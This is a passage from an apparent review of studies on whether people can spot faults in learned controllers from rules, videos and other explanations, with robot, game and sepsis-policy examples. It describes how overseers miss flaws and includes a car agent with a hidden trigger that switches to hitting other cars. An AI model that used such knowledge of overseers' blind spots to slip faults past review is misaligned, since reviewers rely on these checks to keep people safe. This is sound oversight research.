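Depending on the case, participants saw the specification as a raw formula, as English text with each condition on its own line, or as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants tended to prefer the text, and several said it was important to have the symbols' meaning spelled out. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

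So the symbols were probably not the main obstacle. A person who reads "reach the goal at some step from 0 to 40" understands every word, but still has to notice that 40 is more than 30 and work out what a robot could do with the extra steps. A safety manager who asks for a specification in plain English may find it more pleasant to read but still miss the same faults.

Familiar words may even make a rule's logic harder to follow. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the computer scientists tended to reason about those things informally instead of following the logic. Similarly, a manager who reads "person" and "stop" in a plausible rule may think about how a sensible driver treats pedestrians and overlook what the rule permits.

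The length and complexity of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy either, though people did slightly worse on the more complex ones. All the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues note that a real mobile robot would need far more rules for all but its simplest behaviour, so the experiment cannot rule out a strong effect of length.

### Experts were just as sure when they were wrong

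People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28). The researchers first had to correct some participants' ratings of their own knowledge because some people had, for instance, counted everyday arithmetic as knowing formal logic.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Across all participants, it was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A group of 13 is too small to rule out a slight difference, but one large enough to be useful should have been easier to see.

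This is a problem for a company that relies on a hired expert's confidence. But Siu and colleagues note that experts in formal methods often work with specifications at a higher level, such as using them to learn a system's properties, and may have had little practice checking them by hand. They suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance may be more useful, because it teaches people to look for ways around a rule. Some participants said afterwards that the task was harder than they had expected, which resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

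### How readers misunderstand the logic

Other researchers have studied what goes wrong when people read temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their work after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL without time windows, contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. The researchers then tested university students taking a course in applied logic, as well as researchers who had used LTL before. These are the shares of wrong answers:

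| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students who thought aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading specifications was easier than writing them, which is somewhat reassuring because overseers mostly read. But overseers are also supposed to catch the mistakes that specification writers make.

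In LTL, a condition without the "always" operator applies only to the first step, but people often read it as a permanent rule. Without "always", the warehouse rule "if a person is ahead, stop" would apply only when the robot starts. Readers who supply the missing word from common sense would approve a specification that lets the robot drive into people after that. When people wrote formulas themselves, leaving out "always" was the most frequent error.

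Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of these data to see whether the affirmation bias appeared there too. They used questions that asked people to judge whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. People did much better on these questions than in the capture-the-flag experiment. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except the one for the 11 students who thought aloud while judging sequences that broke the formula.

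Siu and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, but the parallel is weak. With only 11 participants, a real difference in favor of right answers could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The tasks also differed, since checking whether one path obeys a rule is far easier than checking whether every path that obeys it is safe. An overseer who does well at the easier task could still approve a bad specification.

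### Making people produce example paths

If people approve bad rules because they think of only one path, making them explore several might help. Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tested this with 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. Each judged ten specifications for the grid game, this time as either valid or invalid.

One group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing any paths. A second group had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but software checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

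| | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, with a software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The groups were small, with about 13 to 15 people each after the researchers excluded eight who gave up and four who were thinking aloud. The results are compatible with checked paths having lowered accuracy by 6 points or raised it by 16. A 16-point improvement would be well worth the extra 20 minutes for a robot that works near people, so the method may deserve a larger trial.

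Overall accuracy was 65%, which looks much better than the 45% in the earlier experiment, but guessing was also more successful with two answers than with three. Suppose that people know the answer in a share k of cases and guess evenly among n answers in the rest. Their accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/n,

which gives k = 18% in the earlier experiment and k = 30% in the later one. These figures are rough, since Siu's participants clearly did not guess evenly. Still, in both experiments people seem to have truly worked out the answer in fewer than a third of cases. Hurley and colleagues say that accuracy of 60% to 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

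### Why good examples went with wrong answers

The paths that people drew help to explain why the exercise did so little. Hurley and colleagues analysed the paths drawn by the group without a software check, 34% of which broke the specification. People who answered correctly were more likely than those who answered incorrectly to have drawn paths that obeyed the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid.

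Someone who believes that the invented specification is valid can draw paths of 12, 15 and 20 steps that all obey the rules and win. These paths meet all the experiment's requirements but support the wrong answer. Someone who suspects a fault has a harder task, because they have to draw a path that obeys every rule and still loses, such as the 35-step one. Without a software check, a person could give the correct answer, "invalid", for a false reason, by submitting a path that lost only because it broke the rules and ran into an opponent.

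Finding winning paths is therefore a poor test of a specification. It is like testing "stop if a person is ahead" by standing in front of the robot. Three successful demonstrations could reassure an overseer without making the robot safer. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing paths may have focused people's attention on a small part of what the rules allowed.

One participant found a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". If it could not, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal within 30 steps. With the invented specification, this second check would reveal the fault almost at once. A safety manager could also imagine a robot trying to hurt someone and ask how it could do so without breaking a rule. This approach addresses the mistake people seem to make, but no experiment has yet compared it with ordinary checking.

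Software could also do part of the search. For a simple game, a program could look for losing paths by itself, but Hurley and colleagues used the game as a stand-in for aims that are harder to code, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, where a person has to judge the outcome. They suggest that software show people borderline paths, because STL can measure the margin by which a path meets a specification. Even if the 30-step limit were missing from the program, it could still display a path that reaches the goal at step 40, and a person who knew the limit would see that this was too late.

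### Did the affirmation bias recur?

Hurley's experiment did not clearly show that plausible rule-based explanations lead people to approve flawed controllers. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Neither did its complexity or the participants' education or familiarity with formal methods.

There are several possible reasons. Having two answers instead of three may have made it easier to say "invalid", and the tutorial had shown participants the different ways the robot could lose. The analysis of Hurley's later experiment also rests on fewer than 500 judgments, compared with 1,860 in Siu's, so it could have missed a moderate bias. The affirmation bias has strong support from one experiment, a little from the reanalysis of Greenman's data and none from the follow-up, so it would be unwise to assume that every overseer has it.

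The problem with confidence did recur in Hurley's experiment, where people were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those with more experience in science and engineering were more confident overall, and experience correlated more strongly with confidence in wrong answers (0.53) than in right ones (0.32).

Neither experiment included a group that decided without rules, so neither result shows that rules make people approve more robots, flawed or sound. People might lean towards "valid" just as strongly after watching a video of the robot or reading its test scores. The experiments also did not compare equally safe specifications that differed in how sensible they sounded, so they cannot separate the effect of plausibility from the difficulty of the logic. They do show that people often miss a fault even when it is written into the rules in plain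 English.

### Claims that rules are easy to interpret

Researchers often claim that people can interpret logic rules. To see how many had tested this, Siu and colleagues searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable", and found 25 that made such claims. Three cited social science research in support. None of the 25 included a test in which people other than the authors interpreted the rules.

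Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, carried out a much larger audit at the same laboratory. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people. This figure is almost certainly too low, because they searched only titles and abstracts for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". They would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a very common phrase.

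Smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite found higher rates of user testing. In one, about a fifth of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated explanations with users. Another covered 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, 17 of which had no user testing. Some user tests are also weak. Suh and colleagues found papers that only asked people whether they thought an explanation was explainable, which measures plausibility at best.

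Several papers from 2025 and 2026 on rules for learned controllers test whether people can follow the rules, rather than whether they can judge the rules' safety. In *ReShap*, 50 people used a decision tree to work out the next action in scenes from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. After four scenes, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao had earlier given a similar task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning.

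Such a task may reveal little about approval. In *ReShap*, for example, one branch of the tree tests whether feature 13, a number that a neural network extracted from the screen, is at most 0.81. A careful person can follow every branch to the correct action without knowing whether that action is wise. Similarly, a person can confirm that a robot's deadline is 40 steps without knowing that the game ends after 30.

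*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used questions closer to those an overseer would ask, such as whether certain robots can complete a task and whether one task must always come before another. Twenty people answered more questions correctly with a new kind of summary than with an older one, but they showed only a limited preference for it. In Siu's experiment, people preferred the text but did no better with it. Asking overseers which format they like is therefore an unreliable way to choose one.

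Other recent papers use substitutes for human participants. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts short rules from controllers and has six language models rate how easy the rules are to interpret. In one example, two rules are enough to drive a simulated car out of a valley, and one of them sets the acceleration to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. The language models mostly preferred the extracted rules to ordinary decision trees. They had no information about how well the rules performed, so their ratings reflect how easy the rules are to understand, not whether anyone should use them. The paper leaves to future work a survey of people and a check that people agree with the language models.

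*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring interpretability by how much time and memory a policy needs to run. Ringer and Tokic also use proxies for interpretability to decide which simplifications of a tree to keep. Veronese and colleagues argue that user studies are subjective and give inconsistent results across groups of users, and they offer measures that do not depend on users. They have a point, since a computed score takes little effort to obtain and anyone can reproduce it. But a specification of 17 to 49 symbols would count as short by most such measures, and Siu's participants misjudged specifications of that length more often than not.

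Work on learning specifications also involves few people. In *CEDAR* (2026), software learned rules for an agent in the video game Minecraft, such as "sleep at night", from a person's examples of where the agent's current version went wrong. One author supplied all of the examples, and the paper warns that a mistaken example can teach the software the wrong rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that learns temporal logic specifications by asking a teacher questions in natural language, and leaves a study with human users to future work.

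Recent studies include tests with people more often than the papers in Siu's audit did, but most of these tests measure whether participants can read a rule or predict an action. None had participants decide whether to approve a controller with a known fault.

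## Experiments on finding faults in learned agents

Several research teams have trained agents to play games, drive or fetch things in simulation, made some of them faulty, and asked people what was wrong. The explanations were mostly videos, altered pictures and short texts, and rarely if-then rules. The experiments are still relevant to the safety manager's decision because most of the agents had learned their behaviour, as a warehouse robot with a neural network would have.

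### An agent trained to lose

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make harmless, and another for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so training pushed it to lose lives quickly.

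A hundred people saw scenes from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decisions, and picked that agent's goal from a list of four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done from a similar scene during training. Another was a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The others covered only the next action, either as a plain-language description or as a heat map of the screen. People also rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it:

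| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People felt they understood the agent almost as well with the description as with the video, but their accuracy with the description was close to chance. The forecast got the worst ratings but the second-best accuracy. Most of its advantage came from the agent trained to lose lives, which people recognised 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people using the forecast did little better than chance.

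When people had only the description, they answered "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was the true goal 100 times. They recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but only about a third of their "survive" answers were right. Towers and colleagues suspect people prefer to believe that an agent is playing to survive or eat dots. With heat maps, people most often said that the agent trained to lose lives was trying to eat dots. Even with videos, people gave that agent one of the three sensible goals in 55 of 100 answers.

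A bad controller can look good without any persuasive rule if the explanation omits the purpose of an action and the reader assumes a sensible one. For example, a safety manager who reads that the robot is turning left will probably assume that it is going round a shelf.

When people were given the description of the next action, their confidence probably carried no information about whether their answers were right. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those were right. The paper reports that accuracy fell with each step up in confidence. It did fall from 55.6% for "very unconfident" answers to 20.8% for "very confident" ones, but there were only 9 answers at the lowest level and 48 at the highest, and accuracy was almost flat across the three levels between them, at 29% to 30%. With videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to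 60% for "very confident" ones, so confidence may be informative when the explanation contains the answer.

No group saw the scenes without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether heat maps were worse than no explanation. Some participants also said that the task or the explanations confused them. But the task was easier than an overseer's because the list of goals included the bad one.

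### Explanations of crashes

People might understand an agent's failures better if they learned what it should have done instead. The program in *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) takes a sequence of actions that ended in failure and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. It favours sequences that change few actions, change recent ones, and would still work if other things, such as the traffic, had gone slightly differently.

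They tested these explanations on 60 people with a simulated car on a motorway. Everyone studied ten crashes. One group learned which of the car's earlier actions to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations and tried to work out the same things for themselves:

| | Learned only which action to change | Also learned what to do instead |
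|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.22% | 42.59% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 18.5% | 17.03% |

These percentages are consistent with two groups of 30. If so, the difference in the first row is one answer out of 270. Yet people who saw the fuller explanations rated them as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the car (p = 0.034). The confidence result is not very strong, because it comes from a one-tailed test on one of eight ratings. Still, Gajcin and Dusparic note that an earlier study of ordinary predictions also found that such explanations gave people false confidence.

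Both groups received an explanation, so both kinds may have helped, or neither. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex for non-experts because they had to connect a chain of actions to a crash several steps later. A statement in a warehouse incident report, such as "the robot should have slowed at the corner", could have the same limits. It may be true and make the manager feel better informed without making them better at diagnosing the next incident.

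### Pictures that exposed a fault

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) got better results in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a game where the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at aliens. One agent could not see its own ship. The researchers had tried other faults, but several were too obvious. For example, an agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half. The two agents they chose had almost equal scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching.

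Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent. They learned that one had a malfunction in its sensors and said which one they thought it was. They then studied 20 screenshots, each shown beside a changed scene in which the agent would have chosen a different action. For half of the participants, a neural network had drawn the changed scene, altering the original as little as possible. The others saw the nearest match that software could find among 25 million recorded moments of play. For each screenshot, participants marked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. They then saw a chart of their own answers and chose the faulty agent again:

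| Changed scenes | Right before | Right after | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by a neural network | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Taken from recordings | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody in either group had named the exact fault before seeing the explanations. The drawn scenes revealed the fault because the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The agent could not see its ship, so moving the ship could not change its action. The recorded scenes often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in some the ship had moved too, which hid the fault.

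The people who saw recorded scenes answered the same questions, saw the same kind of chart and had the same second chance as the other group, so extra time alone does not explain the other group's improvement. The decline among people who saw recorded scenes could be due to chance (p = 0.14). More worryingly, everyone in both groups called the explanations useful, including the people whom the explanations had not helped.

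The success is less general because Olson and colleagues used a special setting of the drawing software for the faulty agent, to make the changes in its pictures easier to see. A developer who does not know that an agent is faulty would have no reason to use that setting.

For the warehouse robot, such software could find the smallest change to a scene that would make the robot stop. If the software often adds a person ahead of the robot but never behind it, even when the robot is reversing, the manager can see from the pattern that a rule is missing. The manager can't see this pattern in the three rules.

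*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) also used pictures of a changed world, this time to explain why a simulated robot failed to make coffee. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. The researchers added a second that works backwards, predicting what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the right action. The agents had trained in a kitchen that never changed, so moving or removing an object was enough to make them fail.

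Seventy people tried to identify the change in four such failures by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, which gives a guesser one chance in 16. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group of 37 also saw a picture of what the agent had expected beside each snapshot. These are the shares of correct answers:

| What had changed | With the expected scene | Without it |
|---|---|---|
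| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four failures | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large benefit, and participants needed no extra time. But the task became much easier, because they could look for a difference between the two pictures that the software had already found. They also had to identify what had changed in the kitchen, rather than judge whether a robot that fails after such a small change is fit for use.

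The explanations also raised reported trust (p ≈ 0.034), although participants had just watched four failures. At least one item in the questionnaire was about "the tool", so some people may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent. If they were rating the agent, the result resembles the camouflage experiments, in which explaining why an aid might err made people rely on it more. More trust could be sensible in a warehouse where staff can keep every shelf in its place, but if pallets move daily, knowing exactly why the robot fails would be a reason to reject it.

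### Human-sounding reasons and tested reasons

The game-playing agents of Ehsan and colleagues came with sentences that a neural network had learned to write from people's own commentary. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, compared sentences of this kind with ones based on tests of the agent. Their software hides one object at a time and measures how much the agent's choice changes. The influence of object i is

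Iᵢ = D[π(·|τ), π(·|τ₋ᵢ)],

where τ is everything the agent has observed so far, τ₋ᵢ is the same record with object i hidden, π gives the probability of each action, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The most influential object goes into a sentence such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian".

Seven developers used both kinds of explanation to look for bad decisions by agents in a driving simulator and in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers had planted ten bad decisions in each task by overriding the agent's choice. In the driving task, developers found 87.1% of the planted decisions with the tested reasons and 66.2% with the human-sounding ones. They also reported decisions that had not been planted. Other specialists judged 18.2% of the extra reports made with the tested reasons to be false alarms, compared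 with 30.7% of those made with the human-sounding ones. This suggests that the tested reasons improved developers' judgment rather than just making them more suspicious.

One developer said that the explanations made sense for normal decisions but not for abnormal ones. If the program highlighted that a unit was badly hurt and the unit attacked anyway, something had gone wrong. A network trained on people's commentary is more likely to produce a reason that suits the action, which removes this warning. However, its explanations did not always sound sensible. One participant read that a car was speeding up because the light was green when the light was red.

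The comparison was uneven because the tested reasons came with replays, highlighted events and a way to edit what the agent had seen, while the human-sounding reasons came as plain text. And with only seven developers, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the sentences. The tested reasons also go beyond what was tested. The words "to avoid the pedestrian" are based on what changed after the car braked, so they present an effect as a purpose. A manager could take them as proof that the car's controller has learned to protect people.

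### Accepting or refusing an update

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes the experiment closest to an approval decision. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants watched it, corrected moves they disagreed with, and then received an updated agent that matched their corrections better. The software chose each update from a small set of policies that the researchers had already trained, and some updates made the agent worse. In each of five rounds, most participants could accept the new policy or keep the old one.

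The analysis covers 280 people in four groups. One group got each update automatically, without a demonstration. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side, either on the board where they had made their corrections, on a random board, or on a board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers told everyone who saw demonstrations that an update could help or harm.

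An update counted as an improvement if the new policy scored higher on average across 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the contrasting board wrongly approved it 27.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for people who saw the original board. Those who saw the contrasting board also did slightly better on updates that had helped, so they were not simply rejecting everything. This is the clearest improvement in sensitivity in these experiments.

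The original board was a poor guide because the update tended to look better there than it was overall. In the group that got every update automatically, the new policy was better on the original board 74% of the time, but better on average across all boards only 65% of the time. Suppose staff complain that the warehouse robot cuts a corner in aisle 4, and the developer fixes it. A demonstration in aisle 4 would show whether the robot still cuts that corner, but could easily miss a new problem in aisle 9.

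Participants' ratings did not reflect which demonstration was better. Overall satisfaction was almost the same for the original board (4.98) and the contrasting one (4.90). Participants correctly thought that the original board better showed how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55), but this did not help them judge the update as a whole.

To find the contrasting board, the researchers scored both policies with the correct formula, which gave 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. Anyone who has such a formula can average the scores and reject the worse policy without asking a person. But a warehouse is unlikely to have one number that covers safety, speed and everything else that matters. The developer could instead look for situations where the old and new robots act differently, but this experiment does not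 show that people would do as well with those. Solomon and colleagues also warn that their way of choosing boards may not work elsewhere.

### Letting people choose what to watch

An overseer could search for the right recording instead of relying on a developer to pick it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that finds clips of an agent's behaviour. The user chooses conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car" and "ends in lane 4", and the software turns them into temporal logic and searches its recordings. In a test, 40 laypeople answered six questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% of them picked the right answer. People evidently find it much easier to use temporal logic to request examples than to judge everything a temporal logic specification permits.

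The researchers then gave 13 graduate students a simulated car with a hidden fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. The students knew about the collisions and had to find the trigger. Eight could search for clips, while the other five had a fixed set of 40 videos. An existing method had picked those videos because the car's choice of action mattered most in them.

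Both groups first guessed the trigger from two example videos and then used their tool to check. A score of 3 meant that they had named the exact trigger:

| | Average score before checking | Average score after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Could search for clips | 1.0 | 1.88 |
| Fixed set of videos | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The numbers are far too small to rule out chance, but the students' behaviour suggests why searching could help. Three of the five with fixed videos thought of the correct trigger but abandoned it for a vaguer one. One complained that they could not look for evidence against an idea: "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". A student who could search looked for such evidence by asking for clips in which the car was above another car but not in lane 2.

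A fixed set of videos can therefore show people only cases that fit their guess, as in the number task with 2, 4 and 6. Searching does not by itself prevent this. One student who had found only part of the trigger became more confident after looking at clips that seemed to confirm it.

With such a tool, the safety manager could ask for every recording in which the robot reverses while a person is behind it. If nobody had ever stood behind the robot, the search would return nothing. That empty result would show the manager which test to run, though it would not reveal the fault itself.

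### Rules compared with demonstrations

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-like format, a graph in which each box stands for a group of similar situations and has an English label. Arrows show the agent's actions and where they are likely to lead. A box labelled "person ahead" with an arrow marked "stop" would mean much the same as the warehouse robot's second rule. The full version also includes estimates of the risk and future reward in each box.

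The 270 participants judged agents that steered towards a goal while an attacker interfered with them. Some saw the plain graph, some the graph with the estimates, and some only the estimates for particular moments. They then chose which was safer, an agent with a safety mechanism or one without. Averaged over three mechanisms, 84% chose correctly with the plain graph, 81% with the graph and estimates, and 70% with the estimates alone.

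The graphs may have contributed little, because everyone had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. No group saw only the videos. The graphs also described the agents badly. They predicted the action correctly 63.4% of the time for an ordinary agent not under attack, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the protected agents. So people correctly preferred the protected agents even though the graphs were wrong about most of those agents' actions.

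Participants also answered questions about what each agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. With the full graph, they were right 77.4% of the time for protected agents and 60.4% for unprotected ones, so they understood the agents less well when something was wrong with them. A tendency to expect success could explain part of this gap.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 286 people took a multiple-choice quiz with suggestions from a virtual assistant. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, including a small decision tree and three similar past cases, and an eighth saw none. The explanations did not change how often people followed the suggestions. People rated some formats, including the past cases, as significantly more explainable than bare probabilities. The researchers wrote the explanations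 themselves rather than deriving them from a learned agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding a controller's faults.

None of these experiments compares people given if-then rules with people shown recordings of the same faulty agent. The Ms. Pac-Man experiment comes closest, and there videos beat plain-language descriptions by 24 percentage points. But the videos showed a whole stretch of play while the descriptions covered a single action, which may explain most of the difference. A list of rules for the whole policy might have done better than a description of one action.

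Recordings and rules probably fail in different ways, because a recording shows what the robot actually did but covers only one occasion, while a rule covers every occasion but may be false for some of them. The choice of recording also matters a great deal, so an overseer can't safely rely on just any video. In the experiment on updates, the gap between two ways of choosing a demonstration was 31 points for harmful updates, which is larger than the gap between videos and descriptions in Ms. Pac-Man.

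A person could use a rule to decide which recordings to request, then use the recordings to check whether the rule holds. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

### Knowing that there is a fault

All the participants in these experiments had some warning that an agent might behave badly:

| Experiment | What people knew | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | One of two agents had a malfunction | 57% right before the drawn scenes, 90% after |
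| Singh and colleagues | The agent failed every time | 27% right without the expected scene, 65% with it |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Every example was a crash | 42% right with either explanation |
| Wu and colleagues | Their task was to find bad decisions | 66% found with human-sounding reasons, 87% with tested ones |
| Amitai and colleagues | Something triggered a change in behaviour | Scores of 1.4 with fixed videos, 1.88 with searching |
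| Shefin and colleagues | One agent had failed under attack | 70% to 84% chose the safer agent |
| Solomon and colleagues | An update could help or harm | 42% right on harmful updates with the original board, 73% with the contrasting one |
| Towers and colleagues | Losing lives was one of four possible goals | 23% to 53% right, depending on the explanation |

The largest improvements came when people knew that something was wrong and the explanation pointed towards it. When they knew only that something might be wrong, they often mistook bad behaviour for good. They accepted 58% of harmful updates after seeing the original board, and in 55% of their answers with videos they attributed a sensible goal to the agent trained to lose lives. The tasks differ too much to attribute these results to the warning itself, and no experiment here varied the warning, whereas Adebayo and colleagues did with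 their dog classifiers. But knowing that there is a fault gives people a reason to keep looking, and the crash experiment shows that they also need a useful explanation.

A safety manager who receives three sensible rules has no such reason. The manager can also approve every robot that arrives, an option that most of these tasks left out. In the Space Invaders experiment, participants could choose either agent or say that they couldn't tell, but they could not say that both were fine. A 90% success rate at picking the faulty agent from a pair therefore probably overstates how often an overseer would catch a single faulty robot.

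## Interviews, usage records and accident reports

Evidence from real work is more realistic than most experiments, because nobody tells overseers on the job that one of two robots is broken, and a bad approval can kill someone. But it is harder to interpret. There is rarely a comparison group that made the same decisions without explanations, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Two studies of professionals fall in between, because researchers set the tasks but let people work much as they would in their jobs.

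### Data scientists and their tools

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, such as missing values that had been filled in badly. They then built these problems into a task and watched 11 data scientists work on it. The task used census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

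Six of the 11 had a model that people can read directly, because it adds up separate scores for age, education and so on. The other five had SHAP, a tool that estimates afterwards how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. The readable model is roughly comparable to a controller that runs on its rules, and SHAP to surrogate rules.

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Another saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

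A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience used the same data and models. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Everyone then rated the model's readiness for deployment from 1 to 7. About two-thirds gave a rating above the midpoint, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The rearranged charts did make people less confident that the model was reasonable, so measuring only confidence would have shown an effect that did not appear in the deployment ratings.

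Participants rated the false charts about as reasonable as the real ones, so the survey did not really compare plausible explanations with implausible ones. It therefore does not show that people approve a model whether or not its explanation is plausible. One person who saw false charts worked out why a married, college-educated man in full-time work would have a high income, "which makes actual sense". People are apparently good at finding a story to fit a chart, and a safety manager could do the same with a false rule.

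People who found the explanations more reasonable were also more willing to deploy the model, even after Kaur and colleagues controlled for experience and for how accurately people read the charts. This is consistent with plausibility leading to approval, but some people might also give high ratings to everything. More experienced people and those who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings. The survey did not include a sound model or a group without charts for comparison. Most participants who gave high ratings relied on intuition rather than a careful reading of the charts, so the charts may have contributed little to their approval.

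### Clinicians weighing a policy's advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied the AI Clinician, the learned sepsis policy also used in the controlled study of 86 intensive-care doctors. They retrained it on the records of 18,143 patients and watched 24 clinicians use it over video calls. Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from hospital records. They had no advice for the first patient and only a recommendation for the second. For the third, they saw a recommendation and the five measurements that had contributed most to how the policy classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a recommendation, a ranking of five possible treatments, and how often other clinicians had chosen each one.

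Explanations improved the clinicians' opinion of the advice but did not make them follow it more often. Compared with a bare recommendation, the chart of measurements raised their rating of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time in all three versions, while clinicians without advice chose the same treatment 33% of the time. Each version had only 24 decisions, so the difference between 42% and 33% is two decisions. The clinicians saw the versions in a fixed order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

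Clinicians differed widely in how they responded to the advice, which the averages don't show. Seven never let it influence them, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either accepted a recommendation whole or ignored it. The other 12 modified it, for example by accepting the fluids but not the drug, or by postponing the drug for a couple of hours. An explanation could also lead a clinician to reject the advice. One could not see why a low level of urea in the blood was a reason to start fluids rather than a vasopressor, and decided against the recommendation.

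Nobody knows whether that was a good decision. The researchers deliberately chose moments when the policy disagreed with what most clinicians had done, and it is unclear which was right. Clinicians agreed with the usual choice of senior doctors 50% of the time with advice, compared with 63% without it. The advice could have made their decisions either better or worse than common practice.

Eleven clinicians said they would want to collect more information at the bedside. One would have raised the patient's legs and used ultrasound to see how the body responded to fluid. Several also said they would decide whether to trust such a system before using it, based on published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. That decision is the closest the study comes to the approval of a whole controller, and these clinicians would base it on evidence of results rather than explanations of single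 doses.

### How often people approve what AI agents propose

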